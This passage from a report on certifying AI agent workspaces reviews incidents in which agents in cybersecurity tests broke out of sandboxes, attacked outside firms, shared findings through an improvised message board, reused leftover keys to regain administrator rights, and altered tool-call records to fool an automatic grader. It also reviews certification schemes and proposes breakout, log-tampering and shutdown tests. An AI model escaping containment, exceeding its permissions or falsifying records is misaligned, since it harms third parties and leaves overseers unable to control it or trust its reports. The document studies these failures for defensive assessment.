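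OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, the firm's ten agents would make more than 3,300 calls. In a September case at OpenAI, shutdown took two and a half hours, long enough for the firm's agents to make 1,500 calls. Stopping the agents may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache, and used it to regain administrator rights. So anything agents can write to may need cleaning before the next run.

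OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for, and it calls the second one preliminary. As the June alarm showed, staff can also receive a correct warning and let the test continue. A hundredfold reduction, if applied to the 700 attackers, would still have left about seven, and one can be enough to find a way out and share it.

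### What incomplete records cost the investigators

METR's three investigators, one from Redwood Research, wanted to know what the agents had done and why. They first received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators checked the selection by taking random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

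For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had used the board. The full set had about 1,300 transcripts and covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. METR found altered tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, but only on the third visit, when it had the larger set and added a search for such changes. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would have left out these alterations, which are among the most important facts about the records.

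Even in the larger set, some transcripts ended early, and a container restart could erase that container's most recent activity from the record. In the final check of 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six to an agent but not an action. They could not trace the remaining message. They could run this check because the message board was a second record of the same events. With transcripts alone, they could not have estimated what was missing.

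The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover the action times within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them. They found moments when an agent had happened to see the current time, for example in the output of a command, and filled in the times between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Stretches with many known times were overrepresented in the test, so errors were probably larger elsewhere.

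Such errors matter when an investigator wants to know which agent influenced which. METR could not always tell who had discovered something first, and could not determine whether one early event had really happened or only had the wrong date. At the firm, an error of five minutes would leave the order of about 50 calls uncertain. An eight-byte timestamp on each of the week's 100,800 calls would prevent this and take up only about 0.8 megabytes.

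OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to change or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so but could not rule it out. If somebody outside OpenAI had held a recent hash of the messages, as section four describes, the investigators could have checked.

METR also had to rely on AI for most of the reading because there was so much data, with many transcripts millions of tokens long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large part of the data when it drew a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. Reviewers of the firm's 100,800 records would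 also be tempted to have AI do the reading, which is a good reason to use a different model and to check a random sample by hand.

### Two accounts of the same logs

OpenAI's technical report also discusses attempts by its models to alter or erase records, and concludes that none of the observed attempts "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the altered tool calls were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

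Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one METR received, but METR guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like its own. OpenAI may also have meant only attempts to change earlier entries, and METR found no successful case of that either. Or OpenAI may have been describing other runs, since the passage belongs to a wider review of training and testing. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. Confirming OpenAI's report was outside the agreed scope.

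The alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive an automatic grader rather than people. METR said better-hidden changes would have been harder to find. OpenAI could settle most of the disagreement by comparing the 96 or more affected transcripts with the logs its monitors use and publishing the result. Until then, a claim that "the logs are intact" should count as evidence only if it specifies which logs were compared, what they were compared with, and who compared them.

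### Other breakouts, sorted by cause

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

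The main causes call for different kinds of evidence:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that could reveal it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration: the boundary was not where the operator thought | Anthropic's tests had an internet connection | An attempt to connect from inside the actual environment |
| Exploited flaw: the boundary was in place but the software failed | OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws in the package service | Attacks by capable agents, or a proof about the software |
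| Permitted route: agents used a function as configured | OpenAI's agents left each other notes in May | A graph of who can write to and read from each service |

A misconfiguration is the easiest of these to find. In Anthropic's case, a single attempt to connect to an outside address before the test began should have exposed the problem. An assessor can run this check in minutes but has to repeat it after every network change. No check this quick can rule out unknown flaws, so an operator who expects them needs a second barrier that does not depend on the same software.

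Permitted routes are easy to overlook because using them involves no technical failure. Part of the attack on Hugging Face also involved no technical failure, because the company's servers received valid credentials that the credentials' owners had exposed. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and cites an incident report by the UK's AISI about unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests.

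Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The problem is therefore not specific to one developer. But a confirmed intrusion does not by itself identify the cause, and an assessor would learn little about what to test from counting such cases together.

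A single incident can also have several causes. At OpenAI, the agents shared what they knew through a permitted route, then exploited flaws to reach the internet. If OpenAI had fixed only the flaws, the agents could still have used that route to search for new ones together.

### The Binance theft and its AI tool

The incidents above began with agents inside a workspace, but outsiders stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, Futurism reported in November.

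People disagree about how much Binance's AI tool mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. On his account, the theft was new because the thieves could use access that Binance had given an AI system, not because they had AI of their own.

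The theft's relevance to certification depends on what the tool could reach that a deceived employee could not. If the thieves could have used an ordinary staff account equally well, a secure workspace for the tool might only have led them to use such an account instead. If the tool combined access that Binance normally divided among several people, limiting its permissions could have stopped the theft. Segal's argument is consistent with both possibilities, because a step in the theft could be new without being necessary.

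The attackers in the theft were also much more patient than those in most tests. They had months and targeted people first, whereas even Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive attackers targeted only the model. A workspace certificate would not normally cover job interviews, but its threat model should specify whether the adversary may already have deceived an employee who can use the agents.

### What disclosed cases leave out

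Most of the breakouts described here happened during cybersecurity tests at large AI developers. The agents had been told to hack something, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers would have, so these cases probably overstate how often an agent in an ordinary workspace would attack another company. They are better evidence of what agents can do once they start an attack, and of which protections fail.

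Ordinary firms may have incidents that they never notice. OpenAI has its own security staff and monitoring tools, and still missed the attack until after the victim had announced it. In Hu's sample, 40% of projects kept no record of security events. A firm using one of these projects could have a breakout and not notice, unless its other systems recorded it. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of security unless the firm can show that it would have detected one.

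Disclosed cases also rarely include the number of runs without an incident. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, but redacted more precise figures. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of the total if it launched 20,000, or 1.3% if it launched 90,000. Even an exact share would apply only to those models, tasks and time limits. Treating the 1,200 as independent failures would also be misleading, because many joined after finding messages from others.

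The developer usually controls the evidence as well. Three days after OpenAI first disclosed its role, executives at other AI companies were asking for details, and OpenAI promised a report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report about a month later. OpenAI also decided which transcripts to give METR. It allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of its methods. METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

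The scope limited METR's review more than the redactions did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes METR's task as covering 7 to 13 July. The agreed dates formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. METR did not examine the first messages in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's response. A workspace assessor would need to know about all of these, and for most of them the public has only OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's records are a partial exception, because OpenAI did not control them, and METR used the published timeline to check when the agents lost access.

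## What existing certification schemes test and how well they have worked

After the July attack, OpenAI and METR had to agree on dates, access and redactions before METR could review it. A certification scheme settles such terms in advance, including who defines the system, who tests it and who checks the tester. Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3 and SOC 2 are established schemes for ordinary computer products and services, and AIUC-1 has covered AI agents since 2025. None of the four requires a test in which agents try to escape from their sandbox.

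### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smartcards, operating systems and firewalls. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes the evaluation process. The vendor writes a security target, which defines the target of evaluation and lists two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements cover what the product does, such as keeping users' data apart. Assurance requirements cover how the vendor developed the product and how thoroughly an independent laboratory must check it. Most vendors start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, which makes competing products easier to compare.

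Assurance requirements come in seven standard packages, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as documented. At EAL4 it also examines the design and some of the source code. The highest levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the code. A higher level means that the laboratory checked the vendor's claims more thoroughly, but those claims may still be modest.

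An early certified version of Windows reached EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. A workspace could reach the same level on the assumption that its agents never try to break out, but the certificate would then give the firm no evidence that the workspace can contain them.

The vendor pays the laboratory. A national certification body licenses the laboratory, reviews its work and issues the certificate, which other countries may recognise. An evaluation takes months or years, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and applies to one fixed configuration. The firm with ten agents would probably change its workspace several times before the laboratory finished.

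### FIPS 140-3 and SOC 2

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, makes signatures and stores keys. Accredited laboratories test a module's algorithms, its handling of keys and, for hardware, its physical protection. The standard has four levels. Level 2 requires a hardware module to show signs of tampering, level 3 requires it to resist or respond to tampering, and level 4 adds protection against conditions such as abnormal voltage. NIST, the US standards agency, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratories' reports and issue the validations.

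The firm could keep the key that signs its execution records in a validated module. The validation would be good evidence that an intruder could not copy the key, but not that the records were accurate.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on whether a service company's controls meet criteria from the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically several months. The auditor checks samples, such as employees who left and the dates they lost access.

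A Type 2 audit could reveal that a third person had obtained the key to the firm's record store. It would be less likely to reveal a flaw in the package mirror, because the company describes its own system and controls, and the auditor does not have to attack anything. Other accountants peer-review the auditors' work.

### Whether certified products had fewer vulnerabilities

Common Criteria has the best evidence on how well certification works because its documents are public. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers and others with a need to see them, so researchers cannot study them on the same scale.

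Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one published vulnerability for 362 products, or 6.8%. The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. About half of those 684 had a vulnerability. That figure may be too high, because products often enter the database because someone reported a flaw in them.

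About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate, and about 40% became public while the certificate was valid. Some of those in the first group may not have affected the certified product, because the matching software linked a flaw in version 5.1 to a product with version number 5.1.2. Buffer overflows, a type of memory error, were the most common, accounting for 892 of 3,114 vulnerabilities. The main types were similar to those in open-source software, so evaluation had not eliminated the usual programming mistakes.

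The researchers then tested whether products with stricter assurance requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. In the table, −1 means that a stricter requirement always went with a lower number or severity of vulnerabilities, and 0 means no relationship.

| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
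|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Range of items under configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |

Products certified to stricter requirements tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but even a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in rank. Other differences between the products could also explain the relationship. For example, a simple device may be both easier to evaluate at a high level and less prone to severe flaws.

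The study compares certified products only with each other, so it cannot show whether certification made them more secure. It also excludes smartcards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. The results give some support to schemes that make assessors look for vulnerabilities, but they are a poor basis for promising a customer that a certified workspace will have fewer vulnerabilities than an uncertified one.

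### What happened when certified products failed

High assurance levels have not prevented serious flaws. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. It let an attacker work out a private key from the public one. The chips and many of the identity cards and other products that contained them had Common Criteria certificates.

The certificates also did little to help governments find out which products were affected. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian health provider sent all EU members a warning that named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's government learned about the flaw only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with their identity cards.

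Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the problem through the certificates. They linked the two products in the warning to two chip certificates, which more than a hundred other certificates mentioned. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different chip with the same cryptographic library. A workspace certificate that listed only the hypervisor and the package mirror could likewise fail to show that the workspace was affected by a flaw in a library inside one of them. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues have since mapped the references among 5,394 certificates to study which products depend on others (*Chain of trust*, 2024).

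Common Criteria lets vendors make minor changes to a certified product without a full new evaluation. *sec-certs* examined 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation, but their reasoning was in a confidential report, so customers could not judge whether they were right.

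FIPS validations have missed flaws too. The *sec-certs* paper cites researchers who found critically flawed random-number generators by reading modules' public security documents. Predictable random numbers can let an attacker guess a key. Publishing these documents let outsiders find a mistake that validation had not prevented.

### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works in insurance. Certification applies to a particular agent system. The July 2026 version, which AIUC attached to its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Many of them, such as those on copyright and offensive answers, have little to do with a workspace.

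Each requirement comes with controls that a company should have and, in many cases, supplemental ones that it may choose. Some whole requirements are optional as well. The controls most relevant to a workspace are:

| Property | Main controls | Supplemental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to breakout | Limit agents to approved services and tools; send alerts when they try to exceed those limits; have outsiders test tool calls every three months | Sandboxes; separation by containers or virtual machines; human approval of sensitive actions |
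| Resistance to external compromise | Test for prompt injection and other attacks every three months; detect attacks; check the identity of callers and encrypt connections | Watch for unauthorised changes to tools; sign messages between agents |
| Integrity of records | Log inputs, processing steps and outputs; track tool calls; control access to logs and set retention periods | Record full chains of actions, including tool results and approvals; make logs tamper-evident, with gaps and reordering detectable |

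A company could therefore meet the main controls for records without tamper-evident logs, and the main controls for agents' actions without a sandbox. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should rely on detailed execution records, including tool results, permissions and human approvals, instead of a model's stated reasoning. But AIUC-1 itself treats much of this information as supplemental.

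AIUC-1 testing is more demanding than SOC 2 testing. An accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC tests agents against more than 5,000 attack scenarios, many of them variants of the same technique. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.06%. The variants are not independent, so the actual bound is higher. It would also not cover adaptive attacks.

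An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. This is frequent compared with other schemes, but the firm's ten agents would make about 1.3 million tool calls in 13 weeks. If the firm changed the model between tests, AIUC-1 would call for an internal test before deployment, while the next outside test could be months away. Mindgard, which sells testing software for AI systems, found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test. A buyer would need to know whether AIUC suspends the certificate at once or gives the company time to fix the problem.

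### Who checks AIUC-1's assessors

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser accepts an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but questions how independent the assessment is. He objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC accredits its auditors itself, whereas outside bodies oversee SOC 2 and ISO 42001 auditors (ISO 42001 is a standard on how organisations manage AI).

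Much of this applies to older schemes too. In all four, the company under examination pays the examiner and has a say in the scope. AIUC-1 differs mainly in how many of the remaining roles belong to one company:

| Scheme | Who sets the scope | Who examines | Who checks the examiner | Who issues the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Vendor, often from a protection profile | Licensed laboratory | National certification body | National certification body |
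| FIPS 140-3 | Vendor, within the standard's rules | Accredited laboratory | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | The same two agencies |
| SOC 2 | Service company | Accounting firm | Other accountants, by peer review | The accounting firm |
| AIUC-1 | Vendor, according to Zeltser | Accredited auditor for documents and controls; AIUC for technical tests | AIUC | AIUC |

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the point of view of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC's staff first help the company find and close gaps in its controls. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and the auditor examines the evidence. AIUC may therefore test protections that its own staff helped to design. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

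The auditors are subject to some checks. Sensiba's accreditation is provisional until it completes a witness audit, in which an observer follows its work. Established firms such as BDO and Grant Thornton also take part, and BSI offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). These firms have reputations to protect, but AIUC still decides whether to accredit them.

AIUC's July response partly addresses the objection about scope. It defines an agent and the larger system around it, including tools, credentials and the deployment environment, and says that an assessment should identify the complete system. But AIUC proposes these definitions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, and the AIUC-1 requirements do not include them.

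Zeltser considers AIUC's commercial incentives the most serious problem, because the company also sells insurance that depends on its certificates. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost them money.

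That reply is partly convincing, though Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies that a partner issues, and earns commissions that may depend partly on losses. It would therefore bear less of the cost of claims than an insurer that paid them itself. Insurance also creates an incentive to prevent losses only if somebody insures and notices them. If an agent erased the records of a leak, the customer might never make a claim.

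AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create false confidence. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that publishing audit standards without oversight can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. A separate board could review AIUC's accreditation decisions and repeat some of its tests. That would answer Zeltser's objection better than adding more auditors whom AIUC selects.

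### The Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs the STAR Registry, a public list of security assessments of technology providers. Some entries are self-assessments and others come from outside auditors. In June 2026 it added AIUC-1 to the registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). According to *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026), organisations already on the list can now display an AIUC-1 trustmark if they hold the certificate. This helps buyers find certified agents, but the trustmark rests on the AIUC-1 assessment itself, so it shouldn't count as a separate assessment.

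In April the alliance's CSAI Foundation announced an annex on catastrophic risk for its AI assurance programme and took over a specification for managing agents' actions at run time, according to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026). It also gained authority to assign identifiers to newly discovered vulnerabilities. These identifiers could eventually allow studies of certified agents like the Common Criteria study, which had to exclude smartcards for lack of vulnerability reports.

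### NIST drafts

NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative but does not certify agents or workspaces. Its AI Risk Management Framework and draft Cyber AI Profile are guidance on managing risk.

More recent drafts deal with evidence. When Zhao reviewed them in September 2026, NIST AI 300-1 covered documentation for datasets and models but left whole systems to future work. An assessor could use it to identify the model behind the ten agents, but not to describe the mirror or the rules on merging code. Another draft, NIST AI 200-2, notes that benchmarks often measure a proxy for the property of interest. This applies to many of the breakout and prompt-injection scores a vendor might offer as evidence.

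An IETF draft on authorising agents, called AIMS, goes further and requires tamper-evident records. But its minimum fields include the requested action without its details, so a compliant record could show that an agent had sent an email but not who it was sent to. The draft is also unfinished and creates no legal duty.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging throughout their lifetime, and other articles generally require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. As Zhao points out, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. It also does not mention tamper evidence.

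Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour or outputs. This could cover prompt injection. The article has no separate requirement to keep an agent inside its workspace.

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Ordinary software repair is not a listed use, so the firm's ten agents would probably fall outside these duties even after they take effect.

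For most of the listed uses, the provider can assess its own system, so compliance does not necessarily mean that an outsider has tested it. However, under the Act, a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption that the system meets the cybersecurity duty, to the extent that the certificate covers that duty. One of those schemes, EUCC, builds on Common Criteria, so a protection profile for agent workspaces could become legally useful if someone wrote one.

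### The schemes against the three properties

In the table below, "tested" means that an assessor runs or attacks the system. "Documented" means that somebody checks evidence of a control, such as settings or procedures, without trying to defeat it. "Absent" means that the scheme has no specific requirement.

| Scheme | Resistance to breakout | Resistance to external compromise | Integrity of records |
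|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Tested if the security target includes isolation; absent otherwise | Tested, within the security target and its assumptions | Tested if the security target includes protection of logs; absent otherwise |
| FIPS 140-3 | Absent | Tested for the cryptographic module only | Absent, though a validated module can protect signing keys |
| SOC 2 | Absent | Documented, from samples of the company's controls | Documented if the company lists log protection among its controls |
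| AIUC-1 | Tested for unauthorised tool calls; sandboxes optional and documented; escape tests absent | Tested for prompt injection and similar attacks; much of the infrastructure documented | Logging documented; tamper evidence optional |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Absent | Documented, often by the provider itself | Logging documented; tamper evidence absent |

Common Criteria is the most adaptable of these schemes, because a security target can include almost any property that a laboratory knows how to check, but its slowness is a weakness for certifying agents. AIUC-1 is much faster and tests the working agent by attacking it, but its main controls leave out the isolation and tamper evidence that a workspace most needs.

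Several certificates together could still leave gaps. The firm could run its agents on a Common Criteria-certified hypervisor, sign records with a FIPS-validated module, pass a SOC 2 audit and obtain AIUC-1 certification for the agents. All four results could be accurate even if nobody had tested whether the ten agents could leave each other messages on the package mirror.

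## Which tests a certificate should require

Existing schemes leave out much of what the firm with ten agents needs to know, so a workspace certificate would need its own tests. The programme below combines methods from the experiments, incidents and schemes described so far. The numbers in its pass conditions are proposals for the example firm. No standards body has adopted the programme, and nobody has run all of it on one workspace.

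### A test programme for the ten agents

| Property | Test | Evidence needed | Pass condition | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Reachability check | A graph of the live settings, and connection attempts from inside | Every path matches a permitted effect; every forbidden connection fails | That no route exists through an unknown flaw |
| Breakout | Breakout attempts by the strongest available model | Ten two-day runs on a copy of the workspace, by a model that has already exploited planted flaws | No run crosses a boundary; the assessor can explain every crash | That the breakout rate is very low, or that later models will fail too |
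| Breakout | Multi-agent run | All ten agents at work for a week, each holding a secret marker | No marker reaches another agent except through a declared channel | That no timing channel exists |
| Breakout | Impossible tasks | Tickets that agents cannot finish with their permissions, mixed with ordinary ones | No forbidden effect occurs; every attempt at one raises an alarm | How agents act when they don't suspect a test |
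| External compromise | Adaptive outside attack | Attackers who revise their text after each reply, on every route into the workspace | No harmful goal completed within the stated number of tries; wrongful refusals stay under a set limit | That a better attacker would fail |
| External compromise | Approval test | Wrong but harmless changes in the queue for human review | Reviewers reject at least 19 of 20 | That they are as careful on a busy day |
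| Records | Deletion and omission test | 100 hidden changes to a copy of the records, including actions that the harness leaves out | The checker finds all 100 and raises no false alarm on an untouched copy | That the record includes events no recorder could see |
| Records | Reconstruction by a stranger | 100 random effects, chosen from the services' own logs | Somebody new to the system traces each to an agent, session and step within two days | Why the agent acted |
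| All three | Timed shutdown drill | An unannounced alarm during normal work | Within ten minutes, all agents have stopped and every service refuses their credentials | That staff would act on an ambiguous alarm |

The workspace has to pass all nine tests. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Each profile is a standard document that describes what one deployed agent may do and how well the evidence supports those limits. A failed safety requirement blocks the profile even if the agent performs well on average.

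The reachability check should come first, because it takes little effort and a failure would make the longer tests pointless. The assessor needs the settings in force, since a diagram in the firm's documents shows only the intended setup. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI developer that has its model look for weaknesses in the model's own sandbox settings. An assessor could run the same check before the breakout attempts begin.

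In those attempts, the agent has instructions to escape and the source code of the firm's home-made proxies and scripts. Ten runs without a breakout would be consistent with a breakout rate of up to 26% (by the formula for zero breakouts in section five), so the test is better at finding flaws than at supporting a claim about rates. The strongest available model may also be weaker than the agents that matter most. Most of the July attack from OpenAI was driven by an internal research model that no outside assessor could have used.

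For the multi-agent run, the assessor puts a different random string in each agent's private files, tells some agents to pass theirs on, and then looks for the strings in everything the other agents read. The firm has to declare its permitted channels beforehand because some products are designed so that agents in separate sandboxes share findings and code. The impossible tickets matter because nearly all the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed with each other were unsolved.

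The approval test comes from Hsu and colleagues, who call it habituation testing. The tester intercepts each wrong change before it can take effect. If reviewers approve almost everything within seconds, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as working without approval of each action, whatever its settings. If the firm failed the test, human review would no longer count as a barrier between the agents and the released product.

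The pass condition for reconstruction is demanding, since METR's investigators fell slightly short of it at OpenAI, but it should be achievable with an indexed record. If the stranger traces all 100 effects, the true share of effects that can't be traced is probably below 3%.

The shutdown drill needs a stop command that works when the agents' own software doesn't. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes this point about robots, explaining that a stop command is not an independent safeguard if it waits in the same blocked queue as the robot's other commands. The assessor should therefore overload the harness during the drill, and afterwards check that restarting it does not silently restore old permissions. The assessor should time the shutdown until the repository, mirror and ticket system all reject the agents' credentials. A gateway's acknowledgement of the order is not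 enough, as the title of *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) states. At ten calls a minute, even a ten-minute shutdown allows about 100 more calls.

### Which evidence should prevail

Suppose a firm runs its agents on a formally verified kernel, and a technician has left the package mirror open to the internet. The kernel's proof is still correct, but the workspace fails the reachability check. An assessor who averaged the two results might call the workspace fairly secure, even though any agent could leave it.

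Singh and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. The assessor lists every kind of evidence that a claim needs and grades each as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim gets the lowest of these grades:

grade of claim = min(grades of all the evidence it needs)

The claim that no agent can reach the internet depends on both the kernel and the network rules, so the open mirror invalidates it. The claim that one agent's program cannot write to another's memory keeps its strong grade because it does not depend on the network rules. Singh and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that does well in simulated web applications with complete, repeatable records. The results support a claim about those tasks, but not a claim that the agent is safe with real accounts, because nobody has tested whether its permissions would contain it there.

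Other clashes are less obvious:

| One piece of evidence | Another piece of evidence | What should decide |
|---|---|---|
| A policy gives an agent read-only access | The agent's credential can write | The credential, because it determines what the agent can do |
| No agent broke out in ten runs | The graph has an open path to the internet | The path, until somebody shows that a control blocks it |
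| A proof rules out an escape | An agent escapes | The escape; the assessor then looks for the false assumption |
| The agent rarely attacks anything unprompted | It can break out when told to | The ability, if an outsider could redirect the agent |
| The harness recorded three answers | The ticket system holds four | The ticket system on whether the fourth exists; further evidence on who sent it |

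The lowest-grade rule can be too harsh on a workspace with two barriers, because it may count the weaker one even if the other is enough. Singh and colleagues allow the assessor to drop a piece of evidence from the list if a separate control enforces the limit without depending on that evidence. The firm could use this exception if network equipment outside the mirror blocked every unapproved address, but not if the equipment exempted the mirror, as OpenAI's network controls did for its package service. The rule also can't show that several strong grades are enough together, since the barriers may interact in ways nobody examined.

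### Compulsory hardware isolation or a choice of means

The argument for compulsory hardware isolation is that a container depends on the kernel it shares with its host, and GPT-6 Astra has already taken full control of a hardened operating system. Requiring every agent to run in a microVM or on a separate machine would be easy to check, and a microVM's start-up time is hardly a reason to object. If vendors could choose any method, some would choose the cheapest and write a long justification to defend it.

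However, a rule that requires a particular technology can exclude a good product and admit a bad one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, offers two mature options for agents that run generated code: gVisor, and Kata Containers, which uses small virtual machines. A strict hardware rule could exclude gVisor, because software enforces its boundary, but would admit an ordinary virtual machine like the one that failed in the Trail of Bits trial. The rule would also be a large change from current practice. None of the isolation levels Hu found in 70 agent projects was a virtual machine, so firms would have to add one themselves.

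Most of the benefit would remain if the certificate specified the required result: "No single flaw in a kernel that agents can reach may open the boundary." A microVM could be the default way to meet this requirement. A firm using another method would have to show why that method meets it and pass the same breakout tests.

Trusted execution environments mainly protect a workspace from its host. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) argues that such hardware does not remove the need to control tools or keep tamper-evident records. The paper sets three requirements: each agent's identity must be tied to its full list of tools, others must be able to verify which model ran, and interactions must leave records that expose tampering. Trusted hardware can meet only the requirement about the model. An agent could acquire a web browser while its attestation report remained valid, and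 no such report would show what the agent did with the browser.

Of the 12 attack scenarios in Zhou's paper, 10 remain possible if a firm can verify the model but does not control tools or protect records. Zhou chose the scenarios, so the count does not estimate how often such attacks would happen. Zhou's argument is still sound. For example, the ten agents could leave each other messages through the package mirror even on perfectly attested hardware. A certificate should therefore require trusted hardware only if the threat model includes whoever runs the host, and trusted hardware should never replace the reachability and record tests.

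### Certifying the workspace alone or with its agent

Certifying only the workspace would be cheaper, and the certificate would last longer. If the workspace's limits hold whatever an agent does, the firm can replace a model or rewrite an agent's instructions without recertifying. This matters more at large firms. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. No assessor could examine each of those agents separately.

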